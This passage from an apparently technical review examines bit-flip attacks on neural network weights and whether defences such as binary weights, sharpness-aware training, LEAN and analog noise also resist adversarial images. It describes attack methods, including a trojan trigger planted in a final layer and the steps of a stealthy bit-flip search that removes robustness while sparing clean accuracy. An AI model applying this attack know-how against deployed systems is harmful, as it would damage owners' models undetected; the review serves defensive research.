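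Progressive bit search relies on gradients that pass backwards through the activations. If the search uses the final version of the substitute f, any unit whose sum is more than 0.14 from zero blocks the gradient, and the search can't estimate what a flip would do beyond that unit. Part of the 12-fold gain could therefore come from gradient masking in the weight attack. Rakin and colleagues tested RA-BNN only with gradient-based searches. Repeating the attack with the wide early version of f, or flipping random bits in the most heavily used channels, would test whether shorter lists of damaging bits exist.

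### Targeted attacks need far fewer flips

Protection against untargeted bit flips carries over only partly to targeted ones. Rakin and colleagues ran the three versions of T-BFA against ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and counted the flips each needed:

| Aim of the attack | 8-bit weights | Piecewise clustering | Binary weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every class to one class | 5.2 | 5.6 | 35.5 |
| Send one class to another | 4.4 | 3.0 | 17 |
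| The same, while sparing other classes | 3.6 | 8.6 | 16 |

Attacks on networks with binary weights needed about four to seven times as many bit flips, but a practical attacker could still make 36 flips. Clustering helped only against the third version of the attack.

The first row also casts doubt on the untargeted counts. Sending every CIFAR-10 image to one class brings accuracy to exactly 10%, which is the goal of the untargeted attack. T-BFA did this in 35.5 flips on a binary-weight ResNet-20, while the untargeted search needed 89 on a similar network, so the count of 89 depended on the search as much as on the network.

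Clustering did better against TA-LBF, an attack that makes the network mislabel one chosen image. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) reports that TA-LBF needed 18.9 flips on a clustered CIFAR-10 ResNet, about 13.4 more than on an ordinary one, but still succeeded every time. Clustering lowered clean accuracy from 92.16% to 91.01%.

Binary weights can even reduce the number of bit flips a backdoor attack needs. Wang and colleagues, who developed Aegis, tested TBT, an attack that plants a trigger in the final layer. It needed 206 flips on an ordinary model but only 50 on a binarised one for a similar success rate.

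TBT may need fewer flips in a binary network because one flip is enough to set a weight, even though each flip has less effect. The attack gives new values to a chosen set of weights in the final layer. A new 8-bit value differs from the old one in four bits on average, if the bits are unrelated, while a new binary value differs in one. Setting about 50 weights would then take roughly 200 flips in an 8-bit network and 50 in a binary one, which is close to the reported figures.

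Wang and colleagues conclude that binarisation makes models more vulnerable to targeted attacks. Their own tables are more mixed. With 50 flips, the attacks' average success rates over the eight combinations of network and dataset were:

| Attack | No defence | Binary weights | RA-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80% | 81% | 52% |
| TA-LBF | 81% | 100% | 99% |
| ProFlip | 88% | 79% | 79% |

Against TBT, binary weights did worse than no defence in five of the eight cases, and RA-BNN did worse in three. Against ProFlip, RA-BNN did better than no defence in six cases. The averages also obscure large differences between cases. Binary weights raised TBT's success rate from 64.1% to 99.7% in one case and lowered it from 100.0% to 63.3% in another.

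The TA-LBF results support their conclusion most clearly. On VGG16, the attack succeeded 52% to 81% of the time without a defence and at least 90% of the time against either binary defence. On ResNet32 it always succeeded, with or without a defence, so those four cases can't show a difference. The budget was 50 flips, many more than the six or so the attack needs on an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet.

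The location of the flips probably explains some of this. Binary activations protect a network by stopping an error in one layer from growing in the next, but TBT and TA-LBF attack the final layer, which has no activations after it. RA-BNN also leaves the inputs to that layer at higher precision. The attacker's goal matters too, since changing one image's label takes much less damage than changing every image's. Attackers needed thousands of flips to make RA-BNN assign all images to one class, but 50 flips were nearly always enough to change the label of a single image.

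So a defence can do very well against one bit-flip attack and fail against another that changes the same kind of bits. Like TA-LBF, an adversarial image has to make the network misclassify only one input.

### Binary networks under adversarial images

Binary activations might help against adversarial images because they can remove small changes in a unit's sum. In the illustration above, the unit's sum on a mid-grey image is 3 and the attacker can shift it by 0.19. With a binary activation the output stays at +1, so the next layer receives the same signal, whereas a ReLU would have passed the shift on.

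But suppose another unit has a sum of 0.1, and the attacker shifts it to −0.09. A ReLU's output would fall from 0.1 to 0, while a binary activation's output would jump from +1 to −1, a change twenty times as large. Binary activations remove some errors and magnify others, and an input attacker can look for the units near zero on a particular image. A weight attacker has less freedom because the same set of flips must work on many images. A network could therefore resist untargeted bit flips but not adversarial inputs.

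The first experiments, in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018), were encouraging. The researchers tested networks with binary weights and activations, and proposed that these networks resist some adversarial attacks as well as saving memory and time. In the worst case, they reported, binary networks did about as well as full-precision ones. They also found that randomly choosing the binary weights of just one layer sharply reduced the effect of multi-step attacks.

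That last result is uncertain, because other defences that relied on randomness failed once Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients. Even if the benefit is real, an ordinary binary network, such as He and colleagues', would not have it, because it uses the same weights every time.

Galloway and colleagues themselves noticed a form of gradient masking. Binary networks without a scaling factor behaved like networks trained with defensive distillation, whose large logits hid the gradient. If the last layer multiplies 512 inputs of ±1 by weights of ±1 and adds the results, its logits can range from −512 to 512. If the correct class's logit is 110 higher than every other, softmax gives each wrong class a probability of about e^(−110), or 10⁻⁴⁸. In 32-bit floating point this rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. Binary weights can cause this even when the activations are not binary.

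Dividing all the logits by 110 shrinks the lead to 1 and restores the gradient. The network's label for every image stays the same because the order of the logits hasn't changed. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) built attacks around this kind of rescaling in *Improved Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*. They concluded that quantised networks, including binary ones, have vanishing gradients that give a false impression of robustness. Their rescaled attacks succeeded almost every time.

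The rescaling result is strong evidence against a large benefit from binarisation alone. Rescaling does not change the network's function, so the adversarial images already existed and the ordinary attacks had missed them. The result for EMPIR, the partly low-precision ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues broke, supports the same conclusion. Neither result rules out a small gain, or a larger one from combining binarisation with adversarial training.

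None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, tested the same binary network against both bit flips and adversarial inputs. He and colleagues, Rakin and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues studied binarisation as a defence against bit flips and reported results only for changed weights. The work on adversarial images used networks that nobody had tested for bit flips.

RA-BNN would be the best network for such a test because it protects so well against untargeted flips. The tester would need to run PGD with the wide early version of f as the surrogate gradient, rescale the logits, and add Square Attack as a cross-check. The comparison should include a full-precision network with the same widened layers, since extra width alone can affect robustness to adversarial inputs. Without adversarial training, RA-BNN's accuracy at 8/255 would most likely fall to near zero, as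 it does for ordinary networks.

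## Training on damaged or perturbed weights

Binary weights limit the damage from a bit flip by changing how the computer stores a network. Engineers can instead keep 8-bit weights and train the network to go on working when some of them are wrong. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, call this the exact counterpart of adversarial training. The maximum is now over changes a to the weights w, instead of changes to the image:

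minimise over w the average of [ maximum over allowed a of L(w + a, x, y) ]

Whether this training also protects against adversarial inputs depends a lot on how it changes the weights. Some methods flip bits, which changes a few weights by a large amount. Others change every weight by a tiny amount, which is more like the changes made to an adversarial image.

### Training with flipped bits

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, started from an energy problem. Running a chip's memory at a lower voltage saves power but makes bits flip at random. A network that tolerates errors in 1% of its bits would cut the memory's energy use by about 30%. Ordinary error correction can't cope with that many, because 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more errors. They combined these measures:

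- **Robust quantisation.** Each layer gets its own range of values, which need not be symmetric around zero. If a layer's weights run from −0.1 to 0.3, a symmetric range has to cover −0.3 to 0.3, and a top-bit flip moves a weight by 0.3. A range that fits the weights reduces this to 0.2.
- **Weight clipping.** During training, any weight that grows beyond ±w_max is cut back to that limit, which is deliberately small.
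- **Random bit error training (RandBET).** At each training step, the trainer flips every stored bit with probability p, measures the loss with the damaged weights, and uses the gradient to update the undamaged ones.
- **Adversarial bit error training (AdvBET).** This replaces the random flips with ones chosen to do the most harm.

An earlier version of the work, *On Mitigating Random and Adversarial Bit Errors* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020), describes how to choose the flips. The attack is a form of PGD on the weights:

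1. Start from a few random flips.
2. Move the weights along the gradient that raises the loss, and round them to integer codes.
3. Keep only the weights that changed most, up to the allowed number of flips, and in each of them keep only the highest changed bit.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Progressive bit search never takes back a flip, but this attack can drop one when it finds a better one.

With up to 320 chosen flips, the 2021 paper reports these results on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives an error of 90%:

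| Training | Test error under attack |
|---|---|
| Robust quantisation only | 91.18% |
| With clipping | 60.76% |
| With clipping and RandBET | 33.86% |
| With clipping and AdvBET | 26.22% |

The fixed budget makes these figures easier to interpret than the usual flip counts. Clipping and training on random errors account for 57 of the 65 points gained, and training on adversarially chosen flips adds only about 8 more.

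Clipping also shows that a defence can work against bit flips without changing sensitivity to inputs. The unit from the earlier illustrations has 100 weights of 0.06 in a layer whose largest weight is 0.635. If the trainer clips the layer at 0.1, a top-bit flip moves a weight by 0.10 instead of 0.64, and the attacker needs 60 flips instead of 10 to silence the unit on a mid-grey image. An attacker who changes the pixels can still shift the unit's sum by 0.19.

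Clipping weights reduces how far an input attacker can shift the sums of the affected units, unless training makes up for the cut elsewhere. Stutz and colleagues found that clipping also spreads out the weights, and they attributed its benefit to the resulting redundancy. If a unit replaces one weight of 0.6 with six of 0.1, it depends much less on any single weight, but an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can still shift its sum by as much as 0.6 × ε.

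Stutz and colleagues also tested bit errors in the inputs, because the chip briefly stores those in the same memory, and found that training similar to RandBET reduces the harm. But these errors were random, which makes them very different from adversarial examples. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit pixel value changes it by 128 grey levels, 16 times the usual adversarial limit of 8. At a 1% error rate, however, this happens to only one value in a hundred, and the direction of the change is unrelated to the network's gradient. Stutz and colleagues' summary of their contributions lists no test on adversarial images.

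### Small changes to every weight

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method meant to improve ordinary accuracy. It looks for weights around which the loss is flat, so that small changes to them do little harm. Each training step works like this:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights, using clean images.
2. Move the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss: a = ρ · g / ‖g‖.
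3. Compute the gradient again at w + a.
4. Go back to w and use that gradient to update it.

There is a simple reason to expect this to help against adversarial images. Suppose an attacker changes an image x by δ, which shifts a first-layer unit's sum by w·δ. Changing the weights by

a = (w·δ / ‖x‖²) · x

would shift the sum on the original image by exactly the same amount, because a·x = w·δ. The size of this weight change is |w·δ| / ‖x‖. In the illustration, the attacker's largest shift is 0.19 and ‖x‖ is 5 for a mid-grey image, so the matching weight change has size 0.038. It lowers each of the 100 weights from 0.06 to about 0.056.

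To the rest of the network, then, an adversarial image looks like a tiny change to every first-layer weight, which is what SAM trains against. A bit flip moves a single weight by 0.64. (In a convolutional layer, many positions share the same weights, so the match is usually only approximate.)

The protection should still be partial, because the matching weight change is different for every image, while SAM uses one change for a whole batch. A change that ruins the prediction for one image but not the others barely raises the batch's average loss, so SAM does little to protect against it.

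The experiments all show some benefit. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that SAM made networks more robust than standard training did, without lowering clean accuracy. They suggest it as a less computationally demanding substitute for adversarial training in some situations, and they attribute the difference between SAM and adversarial training to perturbation strength. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a notable gain in robustness over standard optimisers such as Adam, with an L2 budget of 32/255.

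That budget is very small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10-sized image, it would change each value by a little over half a grey level. An attacker with the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 can make a change 14 times as large. A gain at 32/255 shows that the network became less sensitive to its inputs, but the gain could easily disappear at the usual budget. I expect a SAM network to have almost no accuracy there, like ordinary networks.

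Adversarial weight perturbation, from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), trains on attacked images as well as altered weights. It first alters the images to raise the loss, then alters the weights to raise it further, and updates the original weights with the gradient computed at the altered ones. The aim is better robust generalisation, meaning that robustness to attacks on the training images extends to attacks on new ones. Because the network trains on attacked images, its robust accuracy alone is little evidence that training on altered weights protects against adversarial inputs. The gain over the same adversarial training without the weight changes is better evidence, though even that gain might depend on having attacked images in training.

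Zhang and colleagues tested how well these methods protect a network against changes to its weights. They changed every weight of a ResNet-101 by up to 0.00002, which cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 92.7% for a network trained the ordinary way. Accuracy was 95.8% with a close relative of SAM and 95.5% with adversarial weight perturbation. Their own method, which averages the loss over several weight changes of increasing size, also gave 95.8%.

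A stronger attack on the weights removed most of the benefit, much as PGD does to some defences that resist FGSM. When the overall length of the weight change was limited to 0.1, the method raised accuracy from 82.8% to 94.5% against a one-step attack, but only from 55.1% to 55.3% against a multi-step attack. It also helped less when the attacker could change only 100 weights, which is closer to a bit-flip attack because bit-flip attacks change few weights. In one such test, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 21.7%, still far too low to be useful.

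### Why flatness is not enough

A flat loss doesn't guarantee robustness to adversarial images, because a network's loss can become flatter without any of its outputs changing. For example, rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, as described earlier, changes how steeply the loss rises with each weight but leaves every output the same. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), which links flatness to robustness in the weights, discusses whether such rescaling affects its flatness measures.

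Another way is to become more confident. For the final layer, the total curvature of the cross-entropy loss on one image is

‖h‖² · (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

where h is the layer's input and pᵢ is the probability of class i. Suppose a network gives the correct one of ten classes a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally. The bracket is then 0.189. Doubling the final layer's weights and constants doubles every logit, which raises 90% to 99.9% and reduces the bracket to 0.0027. The final layer's loss is now about 70 times flatter, but the network gives the same label to every image, including every adversarial one.

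Higher confidence can also cause gradient masking, so a robustness test of a network trained for flatness should include AutoAttack's DLR loss.

### Hessian-aware training

Flatness methods designed for accuracy may not help much against bit flips either. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, compared several of them with their own method, which penalises curvature directly. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its trace, the sum of the diagonal, measures total curvature. Computing the full table would take far too long, so they estimate the trace by drawing a random vector v of +1s and −1s and computing vᵀHv, which needs only two rounds of differentiation. Their training loss is

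L + α · (estimated trace from the largest curvatures)

and they apply the penalty only when curvature is higher than before, to keep training stable.

They then flipped each bit of a small MNIST network with 21,840 weights, one at a time, and counted the weights for which a single flip could cut accuracy by more than 10% of its original value.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Weights with a damaging bit |
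|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.73% | 10,544 |
| SAM | 97.15% | 10,621 |
| AdaHessian, an optimiser that uses curvature | 98.88% | 10,473 |
| HERO, designed for small weight changes | 98.27% | 10,274 |
| Hessian-aware | 98.66% | 8,482 |

SAM made no useful difference here, but it also hardly flattened the networks, which weakens this result as evidence against flatness. On CIFAR-10, the average trace was 3,809 with ordinary training, 3,677 with SAM and 2,730 with Hessian-aware training, and each figure varied by roughly 800 or 900 between measurements. SAM also lowered MNIST accuracy, which suggests that its settings were poor.

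The single-flip tests also used 32-bit floating-point weights, where one flip can turn 0.002 into about 7 × 10³⁵. Flatness describes what happens close to the trained weights, so we can't infer much from it about a change that large. Flatness should matter more with 8-bit weights. Pranto and colleagues report that, under progressive bit search on ImageNet, Hessian-aware training raised the number of flips needed from 13 to 31 for ResNet-18 and from 11 to 29 for ResNet-50. The baselines of 13 and 11 are the same as the medians Rakin and colleagues published in 2019. A gain of this size could come from the training seed, so confirming it would require repeated training runs.

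The main experiments damage only the weights and don't test adversarial images. The method might still help against such images, because it reduces curvature mainly in the layers near the output, and protection most plausibly carries over when later layers damp errors. But higher confidence can also reduce curvature in those layers without making the network more robust.

### LEAN and the size of a flip

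*LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) goes after the damage from a flip more directly. To first order, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes the loss by

damage = |gradient for that weight| × 128 × quantisation step

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 1% of weights account for about a fifth of the total damage. LEAN fine-tunes the network for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with two penalties. The range penalty shrinks each layer's outlying weights, which reduces the quantisation step. The tail penalty lowers the gradients of the most sensitive 1% of weights. Across nine image classifiers, the number of weights above the original top-1% threshold fell 5- to 13-fold, and accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point.

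A penalty on gradients could simply hide the damaging bits from a gradient-based search. Rahaman and Bhunia checked for this by flipping real bits and measuring how much the loss rose:

| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Weights above the threshold | Average loss increase from the 100 worst flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.00% | 0.031 |
| Tail penalty only, very strong | 0.35% | 0.031 |
| Range penalty only | 0.13% | 0.012 |
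| Both | 0.11% | 0.009 |

As feared, the strong tail penalty made the weights appear safer under a gradient-based search but left the actual damage the same. This is gradient masking in the weights, and most published bit-flip defences have no comparable check for it.

Nearly all of LEAN's real protection comes from the range penalty, which makes each flip change a weight by less. That gives little reason to expect protection against adversarial inputs, because an input attack doesn't depend on the quantisation step. The factor the two attacks share is how strongly the loss responds to a change inside the network, and LEAN seems to have little effect on it. Measured by gradients alone, the top 1% of weights accounted for almost the same share of total sensitivity before and after LEAN. Most of the remaining sensitive weights are in the first layers, which every image passes through. Rahaman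 and Bhunia say that the gradients there can't be lowered without changing what the network computes.

Making flips smaller does not by itself stop a determined weight attacker. Ten flips reduced the ordinary ResNet-18 to 41% accuracy and the LEAN version to 81%, but 50 flips reduced both to chance. LEAN works best with an error-correcting code that covers the most sensitive 1% of weights. With this code, the ordinary network had 26% accuracy after 200 flips, and a network fine-tuned with Hessian-aware training had 31%. The LEAN network had 94% after 300 flips in all three training runs, and after 500 in two of them. The comparison slightly favours LEAN because the rival methods were run on LEAN's ten-epoch schedule instead of their own. The experiments also assume that the code corrects every flip it covers.

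LEAN doesn't protect against every bit-flip attack. When T-BFA tried to make the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 misclassify one class as another, LEAN with the code cut its success from 92.7% to 3.9%. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, success was 90.7% without LEAN and 92.0% with it. LEAN hadn't protected the weights that T-BFA exploited there, because the weights that do the most damage to one class out of 1,000 are not the ones that matter most for all classes together. An adversarial image is even more specific, because it targets one input. The evaluation covers chosen and random bit flips, but not adversarial images.

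### Noisy weights in analog chips

Analog chips provide a more direct test of whether tolerance to imperfect weights helps against adversarial images. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, used an IBM chip that stores each weight as the electrical conductance of memory cells. Input voltages drive currents through the cells, and the currents add up to the weighted sum of a unit's inputs. The cells never hold exactly the intended conductances, which also drift and fluctuate, and the circuits that read the currents add noise.

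The researchers retrained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with random noise on its weights to prepare it for the chip. They then attacked several versions of the network with PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes a single pixel. The success rate counts only images the network labelled correctly before the attack.

The retrained network was harder to fool than the original even in ordinary floating-point software, where nothing is random at inference. Of the results in this section, this comes closest to a clear case of robustness carrying over from weights to inputs, because the training added noise only to the weights and the tests altered only the images. However, the noise made a small change to every weight, much like SAM's, and Lammie and colleagues didn't test the network against bit flips. They also didn't report a control network given the same extra training without noise.

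All three attacks worked least well on the chip itself, although its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.31% compared with 88.42% for the original network. But the attacker generated the adversarial images for the chip on a software model and then transferred them, whereas it attacked the other versions directly. Lammie and colleagues therefore also ran PGD and OnePixel with the chip in the loop, on 1,000 images. These attacks worked better than the transferred ones, but not as well as attacks on a conventional digital accelerator.

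To find out which of the chip's imperfections mattered, they simulated one source of noise at a time, setting its strength so that each lowered clean accuracy by five points. Noise added to the units' sums protected the network more than noise in the weights did. They attribute this to the fact that the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while the noise on the sums doesn't. This fits the earlier formulas, in which an error Δ in the weights shifts a sum by Δ·x and so has little effect when the incoming values are small.

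It made no difference whether the noise changed on every run or was drawn once and fixed. If the attacker used the same fixed draw as the test, this would be evidence that the benefit doesn't come only from random gradients. If the test used a new draw, the attack was another transfer attack.

A fair test of a noisy network averages the gradient over many runs, but Lammie and colleagues don't describe doing this. For the in-the-loop PGD attack, they estimated the chip's weights from 2,000 measurements of each memory array, which removes much of the weight noise from the gradient calculation. The values passing between layers still came from noisy runs. Square Attack and OnePixel don't use gradients, but they don't settle the question either. Both compare the network's outputs before and after a change, and noise can make a useless change look useful or hide a useful one.

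Repeating the in-the-loop attack with 20 or more runs averaged at each step would show how much of the chip's advantage is real. The test would also need standard attack budgets, because Lammie and colleagues chose their upper limits based on when an altered image no longer resembled its original class.

They expect the advantage to shrink as engineers make analog chips more precise. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to do that, including error-correcting codes and splitting each weight's bits across several devices. Chip designers have a strong reason to adopt these methods, since the noise that hinders an attacker also lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

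## Adversarially trained networks with faulty weights

Lammie and colleagues found that training a network with noisy weights made it harder to fool with adversarial images, but two other studies found that adversarially trained networks were less robust to faulty weights than ordinary networks. Adversarial training could plausibly have helped, because adversarial inputs and faulty weights both shift the sums inside the network. Both studies used random or preset faults, which are much less efficient at damaging a network than bit flips chosen by an attacker.

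### Bit flips in the multipliers

Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Scaling Factors*, ran 8-bit versions of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, on a programmable chip configured as a neural-network accelerator with 64 multipliers. Each multiplier takes one weight and one activation (a value from the previous layer). The researchers added a circuit that could flip a bit in either of them just before the multiplication, and varied four settings:

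- how often a flip happened, from one multiplication in 10 to one in 500
- whether it hit the weight or the activation
- which of the top three bits it changed
- whether a quarter, half or all of the multipliers were faulty

This gave 90 fault patterns, and each network labelled all 10,000 test images under each one. Fasfous and colleagues counted a failure whenever the label differed from the one the same network gave without faults, whether or not that label was correct.

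They trained the networks with a fast adversarial method that perturbs each training image with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. They then tested the networks with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 2. This is presumably on the 0–255 scale, which would make it a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The failure rates in the table are averages over the fault patterns.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Failures, weight faults | Failures, activation faults |
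|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary | 92.03% | 1.04% | 19% | 39% |
| | Adversarial | 81.58% | 72.85% | 30% | 64% |
| | Adversarial, strong weight decay | 77.72% | 70.36% | 33% | 47% |
| ResNet-56 | Ordinary | 92.94% | 4.53% | 17% | 28% |
| | Adversarial | 82.71% | 72.72% | 30% | 56% |
| | Adversarial, strong weight decay | 83.37% | 74.72% | 31% | 42% |

Across all the patterns, adversarial training raised the failure rate from 29% to 47% for ResNet-20 and from 22% to 43% for ResNet-56. The relative increase was larger when faults were rarer. ResNet-56's failure rate rose from 13% to 35% with one flip in every 200 multiplications, and from 49% to 66% with one in every 10.

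The accelerator's faults differ from a bit-flip attack mainly because they are spread over all the weights, while an attacker concentrates errors on the most damaging ones. ResNet-20 does about 41 million multiplications per image, so even the mildest fault pattern (one in 500, on a quarter of the multipliers) corrupts about 20,000 of them. Flipping 20 stored bits corrupts about the same number at most, because the network uses each stored weight at up to 1,024 positions in the image. In Rakin and colleagues' tests, 20 chosen flips were enough to reduce an 8-bit ResNet-20 to guessing.

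Fasfous and colleagues deliberately left out bit flips chosen by an attacker. They estimate that the 13 flips that ruin ResNet-18 have about a 1 in 10⁹⁵ chance of happening by accident, and argue that an attack optimised for one network is little help in deciding which parts of a chip to protect. That makes sense for their purpose, but it means we can't use their failure rates to estimate how many flips an attacker would need.

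### Why the faults did more damage

Fasfous and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' scaling factors. The accelerator stores a real value x as the integer

clip(round(x / v), c)

where v is the scaling factor and c limits the range of values that the 8-bit code can represent. For weights, v is the quantisation step. Activations have a step as well, which engineers set before deployment by running clean images through the network and looking at the range of values in each layer. In the adversarially trained networks, some layers had scaling factors up to about seven times larger than in the ordinary ones.

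A larger step can make faults worse in two ways. First, flipping bit n changes a value by 2ⁿ times the step, so raising the step from 0.02 to 0.14 increases the error from flipping the top bit from 2.56 to 17.9. Second, a larger step widens the range of the next layer, and the accelerator reduces any value beyond that range to its limit. With a step of 0.02, the limit is about 2.5, so an error of 10 in an activation that should be zero shrinks to 2.5. With a step of 0.14, the limit is about 17.8, so the whole error remains.

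They attribute the larger steps to adversarial training, which exposes the network to pixel values that ordinary photographs don't contain. To handle these values, the network learns a wider spread of weights and other parameters, which produces a wider spread of activations.

This is plausible, but a larger step doesn't always mean more damage. Most modern image classifiers, including these, use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's sums to a standard range. If every weight in a layer becomes seven times larger, so do the quantisation step, the error from a flip and the layer's ordinary sums. Batch normalisation then divides everything by seven, so the flip does the same damage as before.

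The size of the step therefore matters only relative to the typical values in the layer, as in the earlier example of the idle unit. Fasfous and colleagues report the step sizes but don't make this comparison, so they haven't shown that the sevenfold difference accounts for the extra failures.

A ResNet-20 without batch normalisation provides some supporting evidence. The scaling factor in one of its layers was 211 times larger than in the normal version, and its overall failure rate was 60%, compared with 29% for the normal version. But removing batch normalisation also lowered clean accuracy to 79%, so the two networks differed in more than their scaling factors.

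Lower confidence could also explain part of the result. A fault changes a label more easily when the network's top two classes are nearly tied. The adversarially trained ResNet-20 mislabels 18% of clean images, compared with 8% for the ordinary one, and probably has more near-ties. If so, it would fail more often even if each fault shifted the sums in both networks by the same amount. Comparing failure rates on images that both networks label with similar confidence would show how much of the difference remains once confidence is accounted for.

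### Weight decay fixes only part of the problem

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + α × penalty

Fasfous and colleagues raised α from 0.0004, the usual setting for their adversarial training method, to 0.05. The scaling factors of the convolutional layers fell back to about the level of those in the ordinary networks.

Their headline result, a 25% improvement in the fault resilience of ResNet-56, is the relative drop in its failure rate under activation faults, from 56% to 42%. Its clean accuracy and its accuracy under PGD also rose slightly, by 0.7 and 2.0 points, so a network can become more resilient to these faults without becoming less robust to adversarial inputs. The smaller ResNet-20 improved by a similar amount under activation faults but lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points under PGD.

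The remedy didn't help with faults in the weights, the kind most relevant to bit-flip attacks. The failure rate from these faults rose from 30% to 33% in ResNet-20 and from 30% to 31% in ResNet-56. These increases could be due to chance, since they are small and Fasfous and colleagues give no figures for repeated training runs. But if the weights' own steps shrank, the rate should have clearly fallen under the scaling-factor explanation.

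The argument about batch normalisation may explain why there was none. Weight decay shrinks all the weights, so the largest weight can stay just as large relative to the others. A method that targets outlier weights would probably do better, such as the weight clipping that Stutz and colleagues used or the range penalty in LEAN. Combining either with adversarial training would be a sensible next experiment.

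Even with strong weight decay, the adversarially trained ResNet-56 failed 36% of the time across all the patterns, compared with 22% for the ordinary version. Fasfous and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation's trainable parameters are the cause, because adversarial training had made them large too and weight decay doesn't act on them directly.

### Weights stuck at zero

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) studies a simpler fault, in which a weight gets stuck at zero. Dangarikar and Merkel used a small MNIST classifier with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. After ten epochs of ordinary training, they trained some networks for five more epochs on a mixture of clean and PGD images (ε = 0.3, 40 steps, step size 0.01). They then set weights to zero in steps of 10%, up to 80%, and measured accuracy after each step. They repeated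 every experiment five times from different random starting points.

Without faults, the adversarially trained network had 98.35% accuracy on clean images and 91.17% under PGD attack. As faults accumulated, its clean accuracy fell earlier than the ordinary network's, and the gap became noticeable after 20% of the weights had failed. Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to this kind of fault. Their result extends earlier work by Tsai and colleagues on weight changes in fully connected networks.

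They also pruned some of the adversarially trained networks, which means removing the smallest weights and retraining the rest. This table gives the averages and standard deviations over the five runs:

| Weights pruned | Clean, no faults | PGD, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.35 ± 0.16% | 91.17 ± 0.92% | 70.41 ± 31.10% | 60.47 ± 29.54% |
| 20% | 98.35 ± 0.12% | 92.25 ± 1.52% | 80.89 ± 13.83% | 71.07 ± 10.55% |
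| 40% | 98.32 ± 0.15% | 91.26 ± 1.27% | 93.60 ± 1.36% | 81.07 ± 4.67% |
| 60% | 98.39 ± 0.18% | 92.32 ± 1.27% | 89.10 ± 7.02% | 78.95 ± 7.37% |
| 80% | 98.33 ± 0.19% | 89.59 ± 1.28% | 72.36 ± 16.96% | 54.82 ± 17.83% |

The spread at 40% faults is very large. A single bad run could account for most of it in the unpruned network, since four runs at 84% and one at 15% would give 70.2 ± 30.9%. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a typical adversarially trained network behaves, and the two curves could easily separate at a different point if someone repeated the experiment. Dangarikar and Merkel make much the same point and describe their findings as directional patterns. At 80% faults, the accuracy of every version was close to chance.

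The ordinary networks also had only ten epochs of training, compared with fifteen for the adversarially trained ones. An ordinary network with five extra epochs on clean images would have been a better control.

If the effect is real, larger quantisation steps can't be the cause. Dangarikar and Merkel simulated the faults on floating-point weights, and setting a weight to zero changes it only by its own size.

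They suggest instead that adversarial training pushes the network's decision boundary (the set of images where its answer changes from one class to another) away from the training images, and that faults push it back. They say their results are consistent with this but don't confirm it. This idea also doesn't clearly explain why clean accuracy should fall sooner, since it might take more faults to push a more distant boundary back to the images.

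Another possibility is that Dangarikar and Merkel's networks depend heavily on a few of the 288 weights in their first layer (32 filters with nine weights each). This could happen if they learned to ignore pixel values below about ε, as a network trained on L∞ attacks did in Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST experiments. Random faults would hit those few weights in some runs and miss them in others, which would also explain the large spread between runs. This is a guess, but counting the faults in each layer of the worst runs would test it.

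Random zeros in the weights lowered accuracy on clean inputs almost as much as on adversarial ones. In the unpruned network, a 40% fault rate lowered average clean accuracy by 28 points and accuracy under PGD by 31. Most of the lost robustness therefore came from the network getting worse at classifying digits in general.

### Flips that remove robustness but spare clean accuracy

An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can try to undo adversarial training without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (Ghavami, Movi and colleagues, 2021) describes such an attack. The attacker flips bits in the weights, then submits images with small adversarial changes that the network would previously have resisted. Unlike a trojan attack such as TBT, this requires no fixed trigger pattern. Because the network still labels ordinary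 images correctly, its owner has no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

The attacker needs the weights and precise control over which bits flip. The search resembles progressive bit search, but it follows two gradients:

1. For every stored bit, compute the gradient of a robustness score and the gradient of the loss on clean images.
2. Keep only the bits whose flip should lower both. For a bit that is 0, both gradients must be negative; for a bit that is 1, both must be positive.
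3. In each layer, flip the highest-ranked of these bits and record the robustness score.
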